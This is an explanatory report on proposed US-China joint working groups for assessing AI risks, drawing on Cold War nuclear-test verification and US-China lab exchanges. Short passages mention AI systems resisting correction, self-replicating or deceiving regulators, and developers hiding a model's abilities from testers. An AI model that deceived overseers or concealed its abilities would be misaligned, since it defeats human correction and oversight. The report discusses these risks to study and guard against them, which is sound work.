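# Joint US-China technical working groups on AI risk assessment: precedents, structure and prospects

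## What a joint technical working group would do

A joint technical working group is a standing body of specialists from two states who assess risks and methods but do not negotiate limits. The same people meet repeatedly, keep records and answer each other's questions between meetings. An American-Chinese group on artificial intelligence would consist of people who build, test or secure AI models. They would assess how large each danger from the most capable models is, how well anyone can measure it, and which precautions reduce it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, is the obvious candidate to staff the American side. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China in AI safety exchanges abroad, could staff the Chinese side.

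*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments stick to assessing risks for now, without negotiating limits. Technical experts in government agencies would regularly exchange information, plans and research, with no concessions traded. Suppose both governments worry that an AI model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The experts would assess how much further the amateur gets with the model than with a search engine, and how certain that finding is. They would not negotiate whether both states should ban the release of such models, or what either would want in return. Each state would test or restrain its models for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The paper calls this approach "parallel", a term it takes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

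This separation lets an expert concede a point of fact without giving away a national position. The separation is incomplete, because whoever settles what counts as a serious risk partly settles what a later treaty would restrict. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, supports a mutual exchange of evaluation methods but says China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks that Washington defines alone. The experts could also spend their time on grievances. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) expected China to complain about export controls and the United States to raise human rights. It advised moving through both quickly, since a working group would solve neither.

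### The tracks

Diplomats sort such meetings by who attends. In Track 1 meetings, officials talk to officials. In September 2026, for example, American and Chinese delegations discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines Track 2 as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors that aims to build relationships and solve problems. On 10 March 2026, for example, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University and compared how their countries regulate the most advanced models. China Focus describes the meeting in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

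Track 1.5 dialogue brings together government officials (Track 1) and non-government experts (Track 2). For example, a Commerce Department official might speak in a personal capacity at a closed workshop with professors and company engineers.

Private talks have proved more durable than official ones. R. David Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), drew on seven years in a single Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, whereas the two governments went two years after May 2024 without formally discussing AI risks. But private experts cannot make commitments for a ministry or grant access to classified files. According to China Focus, joint research and a shared vocabulary survived the political freeze, but the governments did not coordinate on regulation, standards or enforcement. A working group whose findings are meant to influence policy therefore needs to include officials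 or people who carry their authority, which makes it Track 1 or Track 1.5.

### Models and tests

A frontier model is among the most generally capable AI models of its time. One example is Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that Anthropic decided against releasing it publicly.

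The term "frontier AI" has rival definitions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, written by a largely Chinese team with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, applies it to models and to the agents and robots built on them. (An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.) The definition sets no threshold for size or computing power, and the study does not cover military uses. A working group that adopted this definition would have to test agents and robots as well as models.

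Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. China Daily names DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and Moonshot AI's Kimi models as Chinese examples. Users can alter such a model without its developer's knowledge, which makes the original safeguards hard to preserve. Open weights also make access unequal within a working group. An American tester can download Kimi without permission, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

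An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. It would take a separate test to find out whether the help would have been useful to a would-be attacker.

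Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability during an evaluation, through prompts, tools or extra training. One tester might ask a model once to break into a practice network and see it fail. A colleague might give the same model a set of hacking tools, five hundred attempts and a week of training on similar puzzles, and see it succeed. Even if both report their results honestly, they will seem to disagree about what the model can do unless they also report the elicitation they used.

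### Four levels of ambition

A joint group's work falls into four levels, depending on how much trust it requires, from least to most. Mostly, each side must trust the other not to exploit what it gets to see.

Agreeing on terms would be the group's easiest task, because the two sides could exchange definitions, lists of risks and scales of severity without revealing anything about particular models, companies or data centres. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of Chinese state television, put this first among the practical steps for official talks in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It asked which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. The answers would have a practical use, because the two governments have agreed on an incident channel through which each would warn the other of a serious AI incident, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and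 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify.

Some evidence suggests that the two countries could agree on common terms. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 government and corporate documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked, except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump's administration has since rescinded an important American one, President Biden's executive order on AI. Similar wording in policy papers is also weaker evidence than two teams giving the same incident the same grade, and reading documents can't establish whether they would.

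To compare testing methods, the experts would exchange test protocols, rules on elicitation, techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment, and procedures for red teaming (deliberately searching for a model's weaknesses). They would not share results on unreleased models. They would also withhold the contents of the most sensitive tests, because a good biological evaluation partly reveals which steps in making a weapon are hard. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, raise a similar problem with cyberattacks, since estimating the damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. They see much less danger in sharing the general software for running evaluations, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Safety Institute.

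In parallel testing, each state would run agreed tests on the same model, using its own computers, and the two would then compare scores. To do this, they would have to exchange the scores, the exact version of the model, the settings, the amount of elicitation and their explanations for any gap. Each would keep back its classified tests, the dangerous answers it obtained and its own unreleased models. The United States and Britain, as allies, have already gone further. Their AI safety institutes have run a joint testing exercise, which Bucknall and colleagues class as collaboration, meaning that the parties pursue a shared goal. They expect evaluations between rivals to be harder than work on common protocols.

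An open-weight model is the natural first subject for parallel testing, since neither side has to hand anything over. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that China's models are almost all open, while Washington was still restricting the more capable version of Mythos to approved American users in July 2026. A programme limited to open-weight models could therefore end up testing mostly Chinese ones, and Beijing would have good reason to object.

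The most demanding task for both governments would be verification, which means finding out whether another state's statement is true without relying on its word. Bucknall and colleagues give the example that working out what data went into a model is assessment, whereas confirming or refuting a claim that a developer trained the model on one particular dataset is verification. The state making a claim would hand over enough evidence to settle it, perhaps about the computing power used in a training run, but would keep the model's weights, its hardware design and its security arrangements secret. The usual way to attempt this is with an information barrier, which is equipment or a procedure that reveals an agreed test result while hiding the secret data behind it.

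Joint work on verification can still leak secrets. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre may also learn how its owners guard it. A rival that helps design the checking equipment could hide a flaw in it that would let the rival cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

Work on the levels need not follow their order. The World Internet Conference lists coordinated evaluation first and coordinated verification second, but Bucknall and colleagues consider *research* on verification one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, easier than evaluations, because the researchers can limit themselves to information that every party already has. American and Chinese engineers could design a verification device years before either government let the other use it.

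### Why these two states, and which risks

The United States and China together account for most of the world's progress in AI, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. China produced 24.2 percent of notable models in 2024, according to China Daily, which cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of China's open-weight releases had cut the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017.

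*China-US launch AI dialogue* reports opposing views within China on whether two states are enough. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, holds that only the United States and China have the capacity and convening power to bring other countries towards an effective framework. Cai Cuihong objects to a closed club of technological powers and wants the Global South included.

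*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that competitors can cooperate on safety, as Boeing and Airbus do. The two companies compete for every order but cooperate on safety information and standards, because certain safety advances confer little competitive edge. This reasoning does not cover every safety technique, so the case for sharing has to be made topic by topic. Some techniques make a model both safer and more useful, as Bucknall and colleagues note of training on human feedback, and a state that shares one of those helps its rival build better products.

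Four dangers recur in proposals for joint study, including AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse. Cyberattack is usually near the top of the list because a model that finds unknown software flaws can give many people a skilled attacker's abilities, and the damage would not stay in one country. Tech Policy Press relays the view that an attack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects comparable to those of the COVID pandemic. The biological concern is that a model will guide someone without expert training towards a weapon. Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have that help, whichever country's model supplies it.

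Loss of human control covers systems that act against their operators' wishes and resist correction. In a joint statement from Beijing, scientists from both countries named two warning signs, autonomous replication and the deception of regulators, as red lines. The evidence is thinnest for this risk. World Internet Conference finds that misuse and failures in critical systems already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Experts would therefore have less to agree on at the start and more to study together.

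The remaining danger, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns about, is that one state could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate act by the other. For example, an American company's AI agent might malfunction and begin probing a Chinese power grid. Testing models in advance might make such failures rarer, but if one happened, Beijing would need a way to tell within hours whether it was a malfunction or an attack. Specialists could work out beforehand which technical records would settle the question and how much of them a government would be willing to show.

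In September 2026 the two governments agreed to establish the incident channel and an official AI Dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the texts in which they agreed to this. As of early December 2026, neither government had announced a standing technical group.

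## 1958 to 1996: rival experts measure nuclear tests together

On and off for almost forty years, American and Soviet experts met to work out whether either country could detect the other's secret nuclear tests. One group collapsed amid accusations of bias, while another outlasted the Cold War and helped design a treaty's monitoring network. These groups are a useful precedent for what the US and China might attempt with AI, although outsiders can detect a nuclear test much more easily than an AI model's abilities.

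### The Geneva experts, 1958

From 1946 American negotiators insisted on a working control system before any arms agreement, while Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the bomb first. By 1957 both sides saw an end to nuclear testing as a smaller step that might get them past this disagreement. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) recounts that President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before any political talks began. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he agreed to it in May 1958.

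The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to study how to detect violations of a possible test ban. Specialists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada formed one delegation, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. The experts had no authority to decide whether testing should stop. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a declassified CIA account, Scoville describes how the Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to change that, asked for a day's delay, and then gave way. Among the leading Americans, the physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, took neither side.

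The experts considered one physical effect at a time: sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves (vibrations that travel through the ground) and radio signals. For each effect, they agreed on how far away it could reveal an explosion of a given yield, meaning the energy released. Yield is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

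Delegates sometimes changed their minds when shown evidence. The Soviet delegates first offered theoretical calculations of how far away instruments could detect an explosion's sound waves. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

Underground explosions were the hardest case, because a deep one can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce seismic waves too. The Western delegation calculated that policing tests down to one kiloton would require about 650 monitoring posts worldwide, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. After the two sides raised the threshold to five kilotons, the Western estimate fell to 160–170 posts and the Soviet one rose to 130. The Soviet delegation eventually accepted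 the Western figure, which would have put 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with a staff of 30 or more. It also accepted the principle of inspecting suspicious sites, since even this network would leave 20 to 100 ambiguous events a year at five kilotons or above.

Many in the American delegation had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted to keep testing in secret while the West stopped. According to Scoville, every Western representative who discussed it with him had abandoned that view by the end. One reason was that the Soviet delegates kept pressing for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which would have made secret tests harder to hide.

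### How the consensus came apart

The experts had relied on a single underground test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion that the United States had carried out in Nevada in September 1957. In October 1958 the United States finished a new series, Hardtack II, and five of its underground explosions produced significant seismic waves. In January 1959 American negotiators presented a preliminary analysis of the new data, in which small explosions looked considerably harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought.

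Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. In November 1959 they sent seismologists to a second meeting, Technical Working Group 2, but the two governments had given their scientists incompatible tasks. The Americans had instructions to update the 1958 estimates. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, wanted to protect those estimates because a treaty was supposed to be based on them. He treated the 1958 report as legally binding.

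The scientists disputed almost every step, from measuring ground motion to drawing conclusions. Soviet delegates attacked the American seismograph because it did not match the 1958 specification. Fisk answered that no existing instrument met it, including the Soviet ones. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko wanted to discard the readings from two Californian stations, which were far lower than the rest, along with every reading from between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away. The American mathematician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers.

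From the same handful of explosions the two delegations derived different formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and differ more as the explosions get smaller. At one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this gap changed the size of the monitoring task. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

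The two sides also disagreed about whether explosions could be hidden. Scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton test might look like a one-kiloton test. This effect is called decoupling. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, presented the theory together with Hans Bethe, who supported one. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another said it might even strengthen the signal.

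Later work showed that decoupling was real but more limited than the Americans had feared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, estimated that it reduced low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70 and high-frequency waves by a factor of 7 to 10. The study considered the method implausible above 10 kilotons, because nobody could secretly dig a large and strong enough cavity.

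The meeting ended without agreement. The scientists divided strictly by nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Barth found no evidence in the verbatim records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The data were so limited that honest people could interpret them in two ways, and each side's interpretation suited its government. In 1963 the nuclear powers agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

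The 1958 network, which was never built, might have worked better than its critics expected. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian seismologist who took part in later talks, relays an estimate that the network would have monitored the world down to magnitude 3. By either formula of 1959, that is well below one kiloton.

### From magnitude to yield

In 1974 the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They observed it from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Any explosion near the limit was easy to detect and identify, so the dispute was now over how large it was.

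Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude with an equation of the form

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. Magnitude is itself a logarithm, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Neither can come from theory alone. Seismologists fit them to explosions whose yields they already know.

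The constants differ between test sites because the rock differs. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep beneath it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore looks bigger there to a distant seismometer. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these constants for explosions in hard rock or below the water table:

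| Test site | a | b | Yield implied by magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | about 490 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | about 160 kilotons |

The last column uses the equation solved for yield, Y = 10^((m − a)/b). For Nevada, the exponent is (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81, or 2.69, which gives a yield of about 490. For Semipalatinsk, it is (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.20, which gives about 160. An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1 would report a clear violation. With the right constants, the estimated yield is so close to the limit that ordinary measurement error could account for the excess.

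American officials had reason to know from the mid-1960s that the Nevada formula could overestimate explosions elsewhere. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the formula estimated it at 300 kilotons. The same effect helps explain a dispute in 1960, when Soviet delegates reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced as large a signal as a five-kiloton nuclear test would under Rainier conditions, and Latter refused to believe them without more details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the report understandable now that the difference between the sites is known.

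Even so, the US Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well over 150 kilotons in 1976. Its scientific panel conceded a year later that the estimates needed correcting for the rock. However, *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the panel deliberately chose about half the correction the data supported, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. The constants the government used are classified, but with the published ones, half a correction makes a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk look like one of about 265 kilotons.

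From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Some accusers put Soviet yields at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical and close to the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, which is what random error would produce if the Soviet Union was complying. When the office measured American tests the same way, it found about the same number of apparent violations.

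Van der Vink and Paine are not neutral. Van der Vink directed the congressional study and later worked for a university consortium that installed seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had done so earlier. But it is harder to dismiss the same conclusion from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and found from its own statistics that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

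Officials also misused the uncertainty in seismic estimates. They described the estimates as accurate only to a factor of two, and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that fewer than one in forty 300-kiloton tests would measure 150 kilotons or less, and that a cheating government could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

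Random error of this kind shrinks when seismologists combine independent measurements. If three methods are each accurate to a factor of two, the combined estimate is accurate to a factor of about 1.5. The error from the rock is systematic, which means it pushes every estimate in the same direction, so more measurements from outside do not remove it. To remove it, somebody had to measure an explosion of known size at the Soviet site.

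### Private seismometers in Kazakhstan

A private organisation arranged joint monitoring before the two governments did. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the project, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986. E. P. Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, represented it. Each country was to accept three seismic stations around its main test site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to collect data to improve yield estimates.

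Scientists from three American universities, in San Diego, Reno and Boulder, set up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. It was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1986). Berger, Brune and their American and Soviet co-authors described the work in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

In September 1987 the partners set off three chemical explosions of known size. One station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded an explosion of about ten tons, even as waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving. The experiment also showed how strongly the way an explosive is buried affects its measured magnitude. Khalturin and colleagues list a 20-ton charge that blew out at the surface and registered a magnitude of 2.7, lower than that of either 9-ton charge.

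A private group could not ask the Soviet military to set off a nuclear weapon of known yield, so it had to calibrate indirectly. It also could not make its own government use the results. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory. The private project did make it possible for others to follow. In April 1988 American universities and the Geological Survey began a joint programme with the Academy and planned about 20 stations.

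### Each side measures the other's bomb, 1988

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and recorders at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. The speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock give the yield. Officials said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, but at around 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

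In December 1987 the American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister announced that the two countries would test their methods together, and in May 1988 they had a formal agreement on a Joint Verification Experiment. The experiment was limited to one underground nuclear explosion at each country's test site, with both countries measuring the yield. President Reagan hoped it would persuade Moscow to accept routine use of CORRTEX, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The participants came from the weapons establishments, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* identifies members of the Soviet team from both Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories.

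The Nevada explosion, called Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismometers, of a kind American officials had called unreliable, gave 140. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit. A reading of 163 for a 140-kiloton explosion was well within CORRTEX's advertised accuracy, a factor of 1.3, but it made a legal American test look like a violation.

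On 14 September the teams repeated the exercise at Semipalatinsk. In a second statement, Reagan said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on the host's secrets (Reagan Library, 1988).

Moscow had also handed over the yields of five past tests. A Soviet journal published the yields of many more, and a Norwegian seismic station had recorded the waves from four of these. Yield estimates from those recordings came within 30 percent of the published figures, making them as accurate as CORRTEX was claimed to be. In February 1990 the American government stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That September the Senate unanimously consented to ratification, with new verification procedures attached.

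Joint calibration can therefore settle a data dispute caused by a systematic error that neither side can remove alone. The thaw between Washington and Moscow surely helped too, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The settlement was also narrower than it could have been, because independent seismologists couldn't use the data from the joint experiment, which the American government refused to publish.

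Calibration also did not settle whether testing should stop. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban counted this limitation as an advantage. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the institutions judging whether a ban could be verified were opposed to one.

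### The group that kept meeting

While the superpowers argued about the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, a less conspicuous group was preparing for a complete test ban. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after an expert meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a consistent agenda. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

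The group had to specify an international system for detecting and locating seismic events: which stations it needed, how they would send data, and what the data centres would do. The members, mostly seismologists, came from the United States, the Soviet Union and more than a dozen other countries. Swedes chaired the group from 1976. States outside the conference, such as Norway and New Zealand, could take part by invitation. Console reproduces an official photograph from July 1986 that shows a Chinese expert and several Americans.

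The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, which every station would send routinely. Level II was the full recording, which a station would send on request when an event looked interesting. This division kept the traffic manageable in the 1970s, when the stations sent their summaries by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's lines.

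The group then tested its designs in three worldwide trials:

| Trial | Dates | What the participants did |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1984 | Exchanged mainly Level I summaries |
| Second | 1991 | Added full recordings, analysed at centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | Ran a prototype of a single international data centre |

The trials used mainly natural earthquakes, which let the experts test the stations, formats and data centres without asking any government to discuss its weapons. Earthquakes were not secret, so if Soviet and American experts disagreed about where one in Japan had occurred, they could look for the mistake without accusing anyone.

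Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in 1994, eighteen years after the group first met. By then the group had shown that seismic verification was feasible, according to the CTBTO, the organisation the treaty created. The third trial began during the negotiations. By August 1994 its planned network had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. A paper on its lessons, *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), was circulating in January 1996, before the treaty opened for signature that year. The treaty's seismic network grew out of this work, which gave governments a tested design to use once they had the political will for a ban, though it did not create that will.

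### How far the analogy goes

Other countries can detect the seismic waves from an underground nuclear explosion without the tester's cooperation. In July 1985 a seismic station in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the background noise. Training an AI model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon produces no comparable signal. Outsiders might notice the data centre or its electricity use, but they couldn't learn from either what the model can do.

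Seismic signals were also hard to interpret. Experts took decades to agree on what they meant, and setting off a bomb in a cavity could muffle them. A developer can similarly obscure a model's abilities by hiding them or by not looking very hard for them. But physics limited how much a cavity could hide, and engineers could estimate how large it would have to be. No such limit is known for AI. A model's measured ability also depends on how testers elicit it, whereas an explosion has one yield.

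The worldwide network is therefore a poor model for detecting dangerous AI from a distance. The Joint Verification Experiment is a better one, because the host let foreigners measure a nuclear test on its own territory. A US-China group would need similar permission to examine almost anything except models whose weights are already public.

A joint working group on AI could also calibrate its methods, with some changes. Both teams could test the same open-weight model and compare results, but neither would know the right answer. A closer equivalent to an explosion of known yield would be a model that engineers had trained to have a particular hidden ability, preferably a harmless one. If the Chinese team found the ability and the American team did not, the Americans would learn that their method was missing something, and the two teams could work out why. The group would have to repeat the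 exercise regularly, because a new model may differ from its predecessor in ways that make the old calibration useless, whereas the rock under Semipalatinsk stays the same from one test to the next.

Before the failure of 1959, the experts had agreed on conclusions from one underground explosion without agreeing how to revise them. When new data arrived, one side wanted to correct the conclusions, and the other considered this a broken promise. The dispute had little to do with seismic waves, so its lesson applies easily to AI. AI experts should expect their early findings to go out of date much faster, so it would make sense for them to date every joint finding, state how uncertain it is, and decide beforehand what evidence would reopen it.

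The Swedish idea of a standing group also applies to AI, as does the group's practice of testing its methods on earthquakes. American and Chinese experts could begin with ordinary software tasks or harmless laboratory questions, and check whether their procedures give the same answers before moving on to cyberattacks or pathogens. They probably could not take as long as the seismologists, who had eighteen years to prepare before anyone asked them for a treaty's monitoring system.

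## 1994 to 2023: American and Chinese experts in joint bodies

American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together in the 1990s, though they never measured each other's nuclear tests, as American and Soviet teams did in 1988. The two countries' naval officers, epidemiologists, climate officials and bank regulators have also had joint bodies. Some of these continued through years of poor relations, others stopped within days of a dispute, and one was little use in the emergency it might have eased.

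### The weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for a joint group on a dangerous technology is the US-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program. It linked America's three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads.

American and Chinese scientists had been visiting each other since the late 1970s, and the Chinese hosts showed their guests a great deal. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a tour of the Lop Nur nuclear test site by five Americans in 1990. The hosts knew that only two were weapons scientists. The other three had ties to American foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, visited the Chinese academy's headquarters in Mianyang in October 1994 and found its scientists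 candid and curious. He learned later that they had tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week.

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific exchanges with China. Hecker wanted to begin with basic research, which he considered the best way to build trust, but the State Department limited the work to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it. This restriction to nonproliferation and safeguards made the programme easier to defend in Washington but less interesting to the Chinese partner. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks.

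According to Sandia's project manager (Prindle, 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*), no government officials took part in the exchanges themselves. Each country contributed equipment and labour, and no American money went to China. Workshops began in 1996. At one in August 1997, American scientists explained how they help their government decide which nuclear technologies to bar from export. Eighteen people from the Chinese academy travelled 28 hours to Beijing to attend. China issued new nuclear export rules that same week.

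The main product was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998. The two sides showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to guard and account for nuclear material in a vault-like room. China supplied the building, the material and the instruments for measuring it without opening the containers. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that displayed alarms and recorded who entered, and accounting software. The project suited rivals because both wanted to keep the material from thieves and neither had to show the other a weapon.

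In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries jointly analyse the seismic waves from mine blasts, so that monitors of a nuclear test ban could tell them from nuclear explosions. The Chinese academy said this was outside its field. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help others work out how powerful those tests had been. The fear was reasonable, because calibration data had made estimates of Soviet yields much more accurate. An AI group would have to check whether seemingly harmless test results could reveal secrets in the same way.

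### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China possessed secret information about American warheads. In 1998 the House of Representatives formed a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China, and that October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the committee publicly reported on 25 May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, including the W88, which arms submarine missiles.

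The committee was vaguer about how the exchanges were involved. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, quotes the central passage. The committee wrote that formal discussions were supposed to cover only arms control and nuclear material accounting, but that visits let Chinese scientists meet American weapons scientists outside official meetings, which made the Americans easier to target for secrets. It also said that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of such exchanges against their benefits. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, answered that the laboratories had recognised the risk from the beginning and taken steps to control it, and that the committee had not discussed those steps.

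The programme was probably not the source of the warhead leak, since the informant appeared in 1995 and the first workshop took place in 1996. The earlier visits, which began almost two decades before that, could still have contributed. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained warhead secrets through espionage and had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because these might help with safety and nonproliferation. Hecker, who helped to propose the programme and is not a neutral source, says Congress ignored this advice.

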